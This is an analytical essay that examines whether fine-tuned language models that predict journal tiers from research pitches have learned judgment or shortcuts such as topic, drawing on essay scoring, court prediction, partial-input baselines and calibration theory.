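Training much cruder models on the same labels would be a simple way to find out how much the cues contribute. One would get only the topic category of each pitch. Another would get how often each word occurs but not the word order, so it could pick up vocabulary without following an argument. A third would get only whether the paper is a review, a theory paper or an empirical study.

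Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a baseline of this kind. Gong and colleagues compare their models with guessing, untrained models and people, but none of these learned from the labels. A program that only counted words would probably also beat an untrained model, since it would have learned from thousands of pitches labelled with their tiers.

Length is a minor concern because the pitches are all about equally long. Another model wrote them, which also removes page layout and much of the authors' personal style, but topic and genre remain as possible cues.

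If a topic-only model scored 60% in economics, little would be left for judgment to explain. The cue objection would be much weaker there if the model scored 30%. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because vocabulary also carries some information about quality. Still, the test would take very little effort, and the researchers have released the pitches and labels it needs.

### Earlier machines that learned from verdicts

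The worry has a long history in automated essay scoring. In *The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer* (1966), the educational psychologist Ellis Page described a program that predicted teachers' grades. Page used the word "trins" (from "intrinsic") for the qualities a reader cares about, such as fluency, and "proxes" (from "approximations") for measurable features that go with them, such as the number of commas or average word length. He did not claim that the program measured trins. It combined about 30 proxes, and its predictions for some 270 school essays had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' grades.

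Later programs used richer features but had the same weakness. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, worked with students to build a program that generates grammatical nonsense from up to three keywords. In 2014 one of its essays scored 5.4 out of 6 on a commercial grading system. Neural networks didn't solve the problem. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit for Robustness Testing of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, found that replacing up to a quarter of an essay with unrelated material did not lower its score, and that irrelevant additions raised scores on average. These systems agreed well with human graders on ordinary essays, but long words and good arguments tend to occur together in those essays, so the agreement didn't show how the systems would score essays that had one without the other.

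Court rulings pose a different problem, because their text may already reflect the verdict. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained a classifier on the wording of 584 cases, in half of which the court had found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifier was right 79% of the time, and the section on the circumstances of the case was especially useful. But that section came from the published judgments, which the court writes itself. A judge who already knows the outcome may describe the facts in a way that supports it.

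*Using Machine Learning to Predict Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, 2020) reports an average accuracy of 75% across nine articles of the Convention. When the classifier was given only the judges' surnames, it still averaged 65%. A judge from the accused country normally sits on the case, so the names can reveal the country, and some countries lose far more often than others. The study of journal tiers lacks a crude baseline of this kind.

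In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models to ignore information that legal experts considered predictive but irrelevant, including the country. The passages the models relied on then agreed better with the ones experts had marked as important. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. Most of the others used text that became available only with or after the ruling.

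The pitches of Gong and colleagues have a milder form of this problem because they summarise published articles. By the time an article appears, its authors have often strengthened the theoretical contribution or made the introduction bolder because reviewers and editors asked them to. A pitch's framing may therefore result partly from acceptance by a particular journal. Li scored working papers, which partly addresses the problem because they circulated before publication.

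The most extreme precedent is *Deep Paper Gestalt* (Jia-Bin Huang, 2018), which trained an image classifier to distinguish papers at major computer-vision conferences from papers at the workshops held alongside them. The classifier was given only images of the pages, and it was right 92% of the time. At one setting, it rejected half of the workshop papers but only 0.4% of the conference papers. Good papers in that field tend to have a colourful figure on the first page and to fill the permitted length.

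Workshop papers are easy to tell from conference papers because they differ in purpose as well as quality. *PaperScorer* used page images to separate accepted from rejected submissions after formatting clues were removed, and reached only 68.3%. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model can clearly score well on an easy contrast between venues without much judgment. The tiers in economics and psychology may also include some easy contrasts.

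### Preferences that models have before fine-tuning

Language models respond to topic and style even without training on an institution's decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) collected 73,489 articles from 15 large MDPI journals in the health and life sciences. Two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, scored each article for rigour, originality and significance on the scale used in the UK's national research assessment. Thelwall averaged five scores per article, split the articles at the median and tested which words were more common in one half than the other, correcting for the large number of tests.

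The word most strongly associated with GPT-OSS-120B's scores was "we", which occurred in the title or abstract of 55.5% of the higher-scoring articles and 39.1% of the lower-scoring ones. Sorting the articles by this word alone would put about 58% of them in the correct half. Words such as "virus", "gene" and "cells" were also associated with high scores, and "questionnaire", "patients" and "students" with low ones. The headings of structured abstracts, such as "objectives" and "methods", were also more common in the lower half.

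Some of these differences could arise because certain journals are more selective than others, so Thelwall repeated the analysis within each journal, where quality should vary less. "We" was still associated with higher scores in 11 of the 15 journals, and "study" with lower scores in 11. Topic words were less consistent, partly because few topics occur in every journal. "Genes" was associated with higher scores in four journals and "patients" with lower scores in six.

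Thelwall had no expert ratings of these articles, so the patterns might reflect real differences in quality. But the two models disagreed systematically. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses, and Gemma 3 27B to research that used machine learning, so at least one of them must have a topic bias. In a 2025 regression, Thelwall and Kurt also found that articles by authors from large Western countries tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT, although they couldn't establish whether this was bias.

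These models were only given instructions, so the findings don't show what fine-tuned judges do. Gong and colleagues' models did little better than guessing before fine-tuning, so any preferences they had then were of little use for predicting tiers. Thelwall's study does make it plausible that features like these can affect a model's quality scores. Fine-tuning could then strengthen the influence of those that happen to match the record.

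Human experts seem to share some of the same preferences. Thelwall cites an earlier analysis of 122,331 articles from the UK's 2021 assessment, in which expert reviewers tended to give higher scores to articles written in the first person and lower scores to qualitative and educational research. A model that favours "we" over "the aim of this study" may just be agreeing with the experts. Thelwall calls it "perhaps a philosophical question" whether the experts are right to mark down qualitative research.

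### Faithful to editors, but no judge of merit

The second objection arises if reviewers do mark papers down for being qualitative. The method is then a reason for their verdict rather than a surface cue, and a model that does the same has learned their standard correctly.

In 2005 Perelman looked at the graded sample essays released by the makers of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. He told the *New York Times* that anyone who graded them by length alone would match the human graders more than 90% of the time. If the graders were rewarding length, a program that counted words could closely reproduce their grades without judging the writing.

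In psychology, these two achievements correspond to criterion validity and construct validity. A test has criterion validity if it predicts an observable outcome, such as exam results, and construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with tests of qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, which have no agreed standard measure. To support the stronger claim of construct validity, researchers have to check whether a test agrees with other measures of the same quality and whether it is independent of things it should have nothing to do with.

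Gong and colleagues have plenty of evidence that their fine-tuned models predict journal tiers accurately, which supports the models' criterion validity. There is much less evidence that the models measure the merit of ideas. Expert opinion is the obvious alternative measure of merit, but the models and the expert panel were right about the same pitches no more often than chance would predict. The experts barely agreed with one another, so the panel may be a poor measure of merit, but the result still doesn't show that the models measure it.

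Li's study of working papers comes closest to stating this distinction. Li writes that the score does not measure intrinsic merit, and that it captures what top journals accept rather than what gets cited. A separate rating of how well a paper was executed was about five times as strongly associated with later citations as the idea score was. Citations are also a flawed measure of merit, since they depend on the author's reputation and the journal. Still, the idea score predicts placement in top journals better than it predicts influence, so it looks more like a measure of the journals' preferences than of good ideas.

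Li is less careful elsewhere in the same paper, calling the score "idea quality" throughout and justifying this by the judge's accuracy of roughly 70% on held-out economics pitches. But the labels for those pitches are also journal tiers, so this accuracy shows only that the judge predicts tiers and can't show that tiers measure the quality of ideas.

Some of the links between topic and tier don't reflect editors' preferences. The funding gap between topics at the US National Institutes of Health, for example, came mainly from which institutes handled them. Similarly, if insurance papers end up in the limited tier because actuaries prefer an actuarial journal, a model that marks down insurance research is reproducing authors' choices about where to submit. The second objection therefore doesn't rule out the first. To tell whether a model has learned editors' preferences or a shortcut, we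 would need to know whether editors would change their decision if only the paper's topic changed.

### Whether the proponents claim more than institutional taste

Proponents can reply that they never claimed to measure merit. In the March version of their paper, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the publication record favours incremental work over novel work and established methods over new ones. They write that the model learns what the system rewarded, "which is not identical to what is objectively best". The supplement describes the task as recovering the tier that experts and the wider community assign to a journal. If proponents claim no more than this, the objection that models learn only the institution's habits restates their own position.

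Their wording goes beyond it. Defining taste as the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing already makes a claim about merit. The same version also describes what the models learned as "a genuine evaluative representation" and recommends using the models to screen ideas before anyone commits resources to the research.

Gong and colleagues try to define away the difference between an institution's habits and good judgement. They argue that where nobody can verify quality, the institution's long-run consensus is the "operational definition" of taste rather than a proxy for it. The argument has some force, because if no standard exists outside a field's practice, it is hard to say what its editors could collectively be wrong about. But researchers sometimes come to value work that their field's leading journals had rejected, which would make little sense if a paper's merit were simply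 whatever the journals decided at the time.

The definition also creates a problem for the claim that the models have learned judgment. If taste is only agreement with the institution's record, any model that predicts the record has taste, even one that relies entirely on topic. Yet Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to answer the objection that their models might have learned superficial patterns. That objection matters only if taste involves more than successful prediction. So they need a standard for how a judge should reach its verdicts, which the publication record alone doesn't provide.

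How much the gap between institutional taste and merit matters depends on the use. An author who wants to know which journals might take a paper needs a model that is faithful to those journals' preferences, and it makes little difference whether those preferences are wise. But a faithful copy of a field's preferences would not suit a funder looking for promising ideas the field has overlooked, because it would tend to give those ideas low scores.

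## What it shows when a judge still works on shortened input

A judge that rates pitches by their framing and by how they describe their contribution should fail once most of that text is gone. On this reasoning, Gong and colleagues gave two of their fine-tuned models much shorter summaries of the management papers. GPT-4.1 kept most of its accuracy, which they took as evidence that it had learned more than surface patterns. But in earlier research on language models, good performance on shortened input was evidence that a model could succeed by using shortcuts.

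### The same papers in 40–60 words

Qwen3-235B wrote five summaries of each article. Gong and colleagues used one of them, the 120–150-word pitch, for all training and the main tests. In the compression test, the models read the shortest summary, of 40–60 words, for the same 120 papers and sorted them into the same four tiers without further training.

For the study of gaming skills on résumés, the pitch described earlier has about 150 words and the short statement about 40. The short statement keeps the topic and the main variables: the study looks at how gaming skills affect an applicant's perceived hirability and the perceived quality of the résumé, compares gaming with team sports, and varies the level of skill. It omits the motivation, the gap in the literature, the theory and the contribution.

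Another published example also keeps its idea when shortened. The paper is about employees who work hard for the sake of their families and end up in conflict at home. The pitch presents this as the "dark side" of something people usually consider good, and mentions a survey of employees and their partners. The short statement omits both the framing and the survey, but it still describes how family motivation leads to more effort at work and then to worse interactions with a spouse, so an editor could notice that the claim is surprising.

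Since guessing gets 25% right, the useful measure is how much of the accuracy above 25% remains:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{a_{\text{short}} - 0.25}{a_{\text{full}} - 0.25}.$$

| Fine-tuned model | Full pitches | Short statements | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 59 of 120 (49.2%) | 81% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69 of 120 (57.5%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) | 26% |

The smaller model was slightly better on full pitches and much worse on short ones.

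### How precise these figures are

With 120 papers, each score has a 95% margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The smaller model's true accuracy on short statements could be from about 25% to 42%, so it did barely better than guessing.

GPT-4.1 got seven fewer papers right on the short statements. Whether that is a real decline depends on how many of its individual verdicts changed, which we can't tell from the totals. If it lost seven correct answers and gained none, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop (p = 0.02). But if it lost 19 and gained 12, chance could easily explain it (p = 0.28), and the share kept could be anything from about half to all of the original. GPT-4.1-nano's drop is too large for chance to explain, whichever answers changed. Even if it had lost all 69 of its correct answers and gained 40 new ones, p would be below 0.01.

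These calculations account only for chance in which papers were in the test. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, and another run might have turned out differently. The 100 copies of BERT, for instance, differed widely from one another on unusual test items. A second GPT-4.1-nano might have worked on the short statements, or a second GPT-4.1 might have failed on them.

The researchers also point out that GPT-4.1 scored higher on short statements than the expert majority (41.6%) and the best frontier model (38.8%) did on full pitches. That is impressive given how much less it had to read, although the experts' score is within GPT-4.1's margin of error. But the experts and frontier models never rated the short statements, so there is no benchmark for how much accuracy a judge should lose when the input is shortened. If editors' accuracy had fallen by a third, a loss of a fifth would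 look very good. The 25.0% that GPT-4.1-nano scored before fine-tuning also comes from full pitches.

### When success was evidence of a shortcut

The older tests mostly concern natural language inference, the task given to the copies of BERT. A model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. To create SNLI, a large dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type.

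In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Without the premises, it couldn't have inferred whether the hypotheses followed from them, so it must have picked up the habits of the crowd workers who wrote them. Workers who needed a false sentence often used a word such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

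This kind of model is called a partial-input baseline. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried the method on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one of them, it also did better than the best published system that read both sentences. The natural conclusion was that high scores on these datasets were weak evidence of a model's ability to reason.

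Later work showed that this conclusion went too far. A successful baseline proves that a shortcut exists in the data, but a model that reads both sentences need not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a model could solve without the context and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed, leaving the sentence with the shortcut as it was. A model that relied only on the shortcut would repeat its old answers and get all 600 edited examples wrong. The full-input model, RoBERTa, got about three quarters of them right, though only 42% where the answer changed from "might be true" to "must be true". A simpler word-based model got 16% right on one half of the examples and 24% on the other. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered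 more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and data.

A failed baseline doesn't prove much either, because it can miss shortcuts in the data. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise, which is almost useless to a human reader, raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the data contained shortcuts that the hypothesis-only model had missed. They also built a dataset with a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis that predict the answer only in combination. A baseline that is given just one of the sentences can't exploit that shortcut.

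### What the removed text contained

The older tests and the compression test lead to opposite conclusions because they remove different things. The older tests, in natural language inference, remove the premise, which any competent judge would need, so a model that still succeeds must be using cues in what is left. Gong and colleagues intended to remove the cues and keep the idea.

| What the shortening removes | If the judge still works | If the judge fails |
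|---|---|---|
| The grounds for the verdict | Cues in the remaining text are enough | It needed the grounds, or the unfamiliar input confused it |
| The suspected cues | It can do without those cues | It relied on the cues, or the unfamiliar input confused it |
| Some of each | The remaining cues or the remaining grounds are enough | Any of the above |

The short management statements belong in the bottom row. They leave out most of the framing and the claims about contribution, which are plausible surface cues, but also the theory and method, which an editor would want to consider. They keep the topic, which predicts the tier to some extent because journals specialise.

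At the invented journal from the first section, the judge that looks only at topic would get the same 160 papers right from a short statement as from a full pitch, because the short statement would still show that a paper is about payroll. The judge that assesses quality would probably lose a little accuracy because it would have less information. A small loss like GPT-4.1's is therefore roughly what we would expect from a judge of quality, but a judge of topic would also pass the test.

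If a model keeps most of its accuracy on short statements, how much that should change someone's view depends on which alternative they were considering. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that judges quality has an 80% chance of keeping most of its accuracy, one that judges topic has a 90% chance, and one that judges promotional wording has a 20% chance. Someone who thought quality and promotional wording equally likely should now put quality at 80%, since the odds have risen by a factor of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Someone who thought quality and topic equally likely should put quality at about 47%, down from 50%.

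So the test is evidence against the possibility that GPT-4.1 had mainly learned to recognise the language authors use to promote their work. That language would have been easy to learn, since Qwen3-235B had instructions to keep the authors' own terms in the pitches. But the evidence is limited, because the test shows what the model can do without this framing, not whether it uses the framing when present. GPT-4.1 might rely on contribution claims in a full pitch and fall back on topic when they are missing.

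### Why the smaller model's collapse is hard to interpret

GPT-4.1-nano may have learned surface cues, since its accuracy disappeared along with the framing. But it might equally have relied on the theory and methods, which are legitimate grounds for a verdict. It might also have learned combinations, such as a certain topic with a certain type of theory. The short statements break up such combinations, just as removing one of Feng's code words does.

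The model may also have been unused to short inputs. The pitches it was trained on were all two to three times as long, and usually began with a problem and ended with a contribution. The short statements are separate summaries with their own wording, not pitches with sentences deleted, and both published examples begin with "This study examines". The partial-input baselines avoided this problem because the researchers trained a new model on the reduced text, whereas Gong and colleagues kept the old model and changed only its input.

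The instructions may have made matters worse. They describe a limited idea as "narrow, obvious, poorly motivated, or methodologically insufficient", and a summary without the motivation and most of the methods fits that description rather well, however good the paper is. If a perfect judge of ideas reacted by placing every paper except the limited ones one tier too low, it would score 25% on exact tiers, the same as guessing, but its ranking of the papers would still be nearly perfect. Counting how often the model used each tier, or measuring whether it still ranked better papers higher, would distinguish such a judge from one that was guessing.

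### Whether model size explains the difference

Gong and colleagues believe that both models learned to evaluate ideas, but that only the larger one had enough capacity to apply what it had learned to an unfamiliar kind of input. They think the smaller one became too specialised in the format of its training data. GPT-4.1 also transferred best to other fields, which fits their explanation.

Two models with one training run each are weak evidence for a claim about model size, especially as OpenAI hasn't published how large they are. Their training also differed, with four passes through the data for GPT-4.1 and three for GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers also fine-tuned two Qwen models of known size on the same pitches, but report no compression results for them.

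Better evidence on size comes from a different task. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's work and identify the step where it went wrong. One set had 311 logs, each with a deliberately introduced error. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. A rule that always chose the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignored what the text said.

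Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B on these logs, with two runs each. All four judges scored at least 99.7%. The researchers then extended the reasoning past the error, where it had previously stopped, with plausible further reasoning. Accuracy fell by 98 and 99 percentage points in the smaller model's two runs, and by 36 and 31 in the larger model's. Size may not be the only reason for this gap, because the models also belong to different generations, but the gap is larger than the difference between runs of the same model.

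This supports the idea that larger models cope better when the input changes, but coping better doesn't show that a model has learned to judge, because the larger model had learned the shortcut too. Before fine-tuning, the same added text lowered its score by only 4.5 points. A larger model may be better at applying whatever rule it has learned, including a bad one. Perhaps GPT-4.1 could tell from the words "applicants" and "resume" that a paper belongs in a journal of personnel psychology, while GPT-4.1-nano also needed the names of theories and methods.

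### Judges that can't see the question

Other recent studies have removed the question and asked a model to assess the answer alone. Most concern reward models, which score answers so that developers can select the best ones or train another model to produce similar ones.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model write several solutions to each maths problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With 16 solutions per problem, the selected solution was right 66.5% of the time on average across four benchmarks. When they removed the problem from the reward model's input, accuracy fell only to 66.1%. They concluded that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it answers the question.

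The gap looks small partly because selection didn't help much. Accuracy was 64.4% without selection, so hiding the problem removed 0.4 points of a 2.1-point gain. With only four solutions to choose from, hiding it removed half of a 1.8-point gain. The reward model's scores also changed more when the researchers altered the numbers in the problem than when they removed the problem, which wouldn't happen if the model ignored it. A written solution usually repeats the relevant figures and shows the working, so a good maths teacher could find many mistakes without seeing the question. As with the short management statements, success on the reduced input could come from either a shortcut or a proper assessment.

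In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) replaced every prompt shown to the judge models with the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond." With the original prompts, the models' average scores for each prompt's answers had correlated with human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Under the generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Yet the scores still varied systematically with the original prompt, and for two Claude judges the share of variation between prompts hardly changed. So a judge's scores can keep much of their structure on reduced input while no longer agreeing with people's. The researchers add that the generic instruction may itself have confused the models because it was unlike their usual input.

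Removing text can even make a judge more accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), some judges assessed answers without seeing the source document. The researchers predicted that hiding the question as well would lower the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and bad answers) by at least 0.10, but it rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The question had evidently misled these judges more than it helped them. A change in accuracy after shortening therefore doesn't directly measure the value of the missing text.

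### What a convincing compression test would need

Researchers should name the suspected cue before the test and write down the score each explanation predicts. The prediction about the hidden question was wrong, but because the researchers had recorded a number beforehand, nobody could later claim to have expected the rise. For the management papers, "surface cues" is too vague to make such a prediction. "Claims about the paper's contribution" and "topic" are both specific enough, but they call for different tests.

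The next step is to remove only that cue. To test whether a judge relies on contribution claims, researchers could replace the sentence making that claim in each pitch with a neutral one of the same length, leaving the theory, method and topic alone. They would also need a control edit that changes about as much text elsewhere. Xu and Gao included such a control for one run of each model, adding a generic sentence to every step before the error. This left the telltale stop in the reasoning where it was, and accuracy didn't fall, so the added text itself was evidently not what had made the judges fail.

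Training a new copy of GPT-4.1-nano on short statements would help explain why the original's score collapsed on them. If the new copy also scored about 33%, the statements would contain too little for a model of that kind to learn from, and the loss of information would explain the collapse. If it scored about 57%, the information must be there, and the original model either relied on something else or couldn't handle the format. Fine-tuning this model costs about $10 per field, so the experiment would be cheap.

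A baseline that predicts a paper's tier from its topic alone would show how much of GPT-4.1's 49% on the short statements could come from topic. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the papers the baseline got wrong would be more informative than its overall score. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI this way, using a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. The best of the three systems they tested got 93.4% right on the examples that classifier solved and 72.7% on the rest.

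It would also help to compare verdicts paper by paper, because totals can match even when many of the verdicts differ. On another set of agent logs, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier each identified 82 of 163 errors correctly, but only 36 of those errors were the same. If the papers GPT-4.1 judged correctly from short statements were mostly the ones it judged correctly from full pitches, it would be more plausible that it applied one rule to both.

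Much of the material for better tests already exists. Besides the pitch and the short statement, Qwen3-235B wrote three other summaries of each article. Two are 100–130 words long, one focusing on the gap in the literature and the other on the theory and research model. The third covers the claimed contributions in 80–100 words. These summaries change the emphasis without changing the length nearly as much as the short statement does. If GPT-4.1-nano did well on the two longer ones, the brevity of the short statements would be a likely reason for its collapse. If it did well only on the summary of contributions, that would suggest it relies on how authors present their work. The summaries can't be used to test whether a model relies on topic, because a reader can identify the topic from any of them.

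With only 120 management papers, a test could easily miss moderate differences, particularly after excluding papers whose outcomes can be predicted correctly from their topic. The other seven fields have larger test sets. Psychology would be a good place to start, because its best model is much more accurate than management's, which leaves more room for a drop, and genre is an obvious cue to specify before the test.

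## What well-placed confidence shows

Another sign of judgment, according to Gong and colleagues, is that their models were more confident when right than when wrong. They call knowing what one knows "a hallmark of expertise", and argue that it gives what the models learned "the internal structure of genuine evaluative judgment rather than surface pattern matching". But a model that only recognises cues can also be more confident when its cues are reliable.

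### How to measure confidence

A judge's confidence is the rescaled probability it gives to the tier it chooses. With four tiers, this can't fall below 25%. A judge is perfectly calibrated if its confidence always equals its chance of being right. For example, it would be right in 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_b$ by its size:

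$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a judge is 90% confident in half of its verdicts and gets 80% of those right. It is 50% confident in the other half and gets 50% right. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

The *confidence gap* is the mean confidence on correct verdicts minus the mean confidence on wrong ones. A judge that gives every verdict 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it has no gap, so its confidence can't help anyone find the mistakes. *Selective prediction* uses the gap by accepting only the most confident verdicts and passing the rest to people.

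### The results in eight fields

Gong and colleagues calculated these measures for all 24 models in the main study. The gaps and the accuracy on the most confident tenth are averages over the three models in each field.

| Field | Confidence gap | ECE, Qwen3-4B | ECE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | ECE, GPT-4.1-nano | Accuracy on most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.237 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 100% |
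| Sociology | 0.176 | 0.180 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 98.3% |
| Economics | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.178 | 0.084 | 98.3% |
| Public administration | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.141 | 0.092 | 93.3% |
| Business and finance | 0.116 | 0.110 | 0.219 | 0.103 | 90.0% |
| Communication | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.099 | 0.142 | 98.3% |
| Political science | 0.083 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.078 | 81.7% |
| Management | 0.067 | 0.358 | 0.146 | 0.096 | 97.2% |

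Chance is unlikely to explain any of the 24 positive gaps (the largest p-value was 0.014). The models were right 94.6% of the time on average on the most confident tenth of their verdicts. That tenth is only 20 pitches per model, or 12 in management, so even a model that got all 20 right could have a true accuracy of only about 83%.

GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest average ECE, at 0.092. That is close to the ECE of around 0.08 that a perfectly calibrated judge would typically get on this test, because with 200 pitches in ten bins, each bin's accuracy varies by chance.

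GPT-5.5, which was given only instructions, averaged an ECE of 0.626 with 32.4% accuracy. If it was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its mean confidence was about 95%. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate model in management and the worst calibrated of all 24, and the same reasoning puts its mean confidence in that field at about 95% too. Its confidence was far too high but still helped to identify the safer verdicts, since 11 of its 12 most confident management verdicts were right.

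The human experts did worse on this measure. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.58 when they matched the journal's tier and 3.46 when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.27). The junior researchers' difference was similar, 3.58 against 3.40, but it was statistically significant with 2,530 ratings, compared with the experts' 384. The expert panel was too small to rule out a weak relation between confidence and accuracy.

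The comparison with experts poses a problem for the argument it is meant to support. If experienced editors have judgment but their confidence doesn't track their accuracy, then judgment doesn't require well-placed confidence. A proponent could reply that the editors are poor judges. Even then, the models' well-placed confidence is evidence of judgment only if a model without judgment would lack such confidence.

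### Every calibrated classifier with varying confidence has a gap

Let $c$ be a classifier's confidence and $a$ its overall accuracy. If it is perfectly calibrated, verdicts given with confidence $c$ are right with probability $c$, so the mean of $c$ is $a$. Weighting each level of confidence by how often it leads to a correct or a wrong verdict gives

$$E[c \mid \text{right}] = \frac{E[c^2]}{a}, \qquad E[c \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{E[c(1-c)]}{1-a} = \frac{a - E[c^2]}{1-a}.$$

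Subtracting the second from the first gives the confidence gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{E[c^2] - a^2}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{a(1-a)}.$$

So any calibrated classifier has a positive gap unless it is equally confident in all its predictions. This holds whether its confidence comes from quality or from a surface cue.

Suppose a judge looks for only one cue, such as a subject that a few specialist journals cover. The cue is present in 40% of pitches, and the judge gets 85% of those right. It gets 35% of the rest right, which is little better than guessing. Its accuracy is $0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.55$, about the same as the best models in public administration and in business and finance. If its confidence is 85% when it sees the cue and 35% when it doesn't, its ECE is zero. The variance of its confidence is 0.06, so its gap is $0.06/(0.55 \times 0.45) \approx 0.24$,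 slightly more than the largest field average that Gong and colleagues found. Accepting only its confident verdicts would give 85% accuracy on 40% of the pitches.

The actual economics results could arise in a similar way. Qwen3-30B-A3B was right in 94% of the 82 verdicts that placed economics pitches in the two lower tiers, but in only 53% of its 118 upper-tier verdicts. A judge that gave the same verdicts, with 94% confidence in each lower-tier verdict and 53% in each upper-tier one, would be perfectly calibrated and have a gap of 0.20. The three economics models had an average gap of 0.164. A model could be this confident about the lower tiers just because it recognised their specialist subjects. The lower-tier pitches might also be easier to judge on their merits, so the model's confidence neither shows that it used subject nor rules it out.

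In the invented journal from the first section, adding a surface cue makes a judge look more like an expert by the measure Gong and colleagues use. The judge that relies on quality alone is right 80% of the time on every kind of paper, so its confidence is always 80% and its gap is zero. The judge that weighs both quality and topic is 94% confident when the two agree and 50% confident when they conflict, which gives it a gap of 0.26.

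### Why training tends to produce calibration

These judges are fine-tuned on recorded verdicts to lower the log loss, which is a *proper loss*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model states the true probabilities. Suppose a judge gives 80% confidence to a group of verdicts and gets 60% of them right. If the loss counts only whether each verdict was right, it averages 0.78 on the group. Lowering the judge's confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.67, even if the judge understood the pitches no better.

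Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a formal version of this for yes-or-no predictions in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. A model is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its stated probabilities would lower its loss by much. They suggest that well-trained neural networks are often calibrated because training has already made these simple improvements. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the idea to language models.

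However, minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which even logistic regression, a simple standard method, ends up badly calibrated. They also point out that calibration requires that no easy gains remain on new data, whereas training removes them on the training data. A model that fits a small training set too closely can become overconfident. This may have happened to Qwen3-4B in management, although it was well calibrated in communication, where it had fewer training pairs.

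In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested how the training method affects the reliability of a model's confidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including question answering and sorting news stories, and measured confidence much as Gong and colleagues did. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average ECE on these tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas training on rewards or preferences made confidence less reliable. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning pushing a model towards whichever answer scores best, even when it is only slightly better. Nearly all current models go through such training last, which probably explains part of GPT-5.5's overconfidence. The contrast between GPT-5.5 and the fine-tuned judges therefore reflects how they were trained, and can't show that the fine-tuned models learned to judge.

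Calibration can also change without changing a judge's verdicts. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-probabilities of the four tiers by a single fitted number and rescales them. This would probably remove much of Qwen3-4B's calibration error in management without changing which tier it picks for any pitch. Because a single number fitted after training can improve calibration, good calibration is weak evidence about what the model uses in a pitch.

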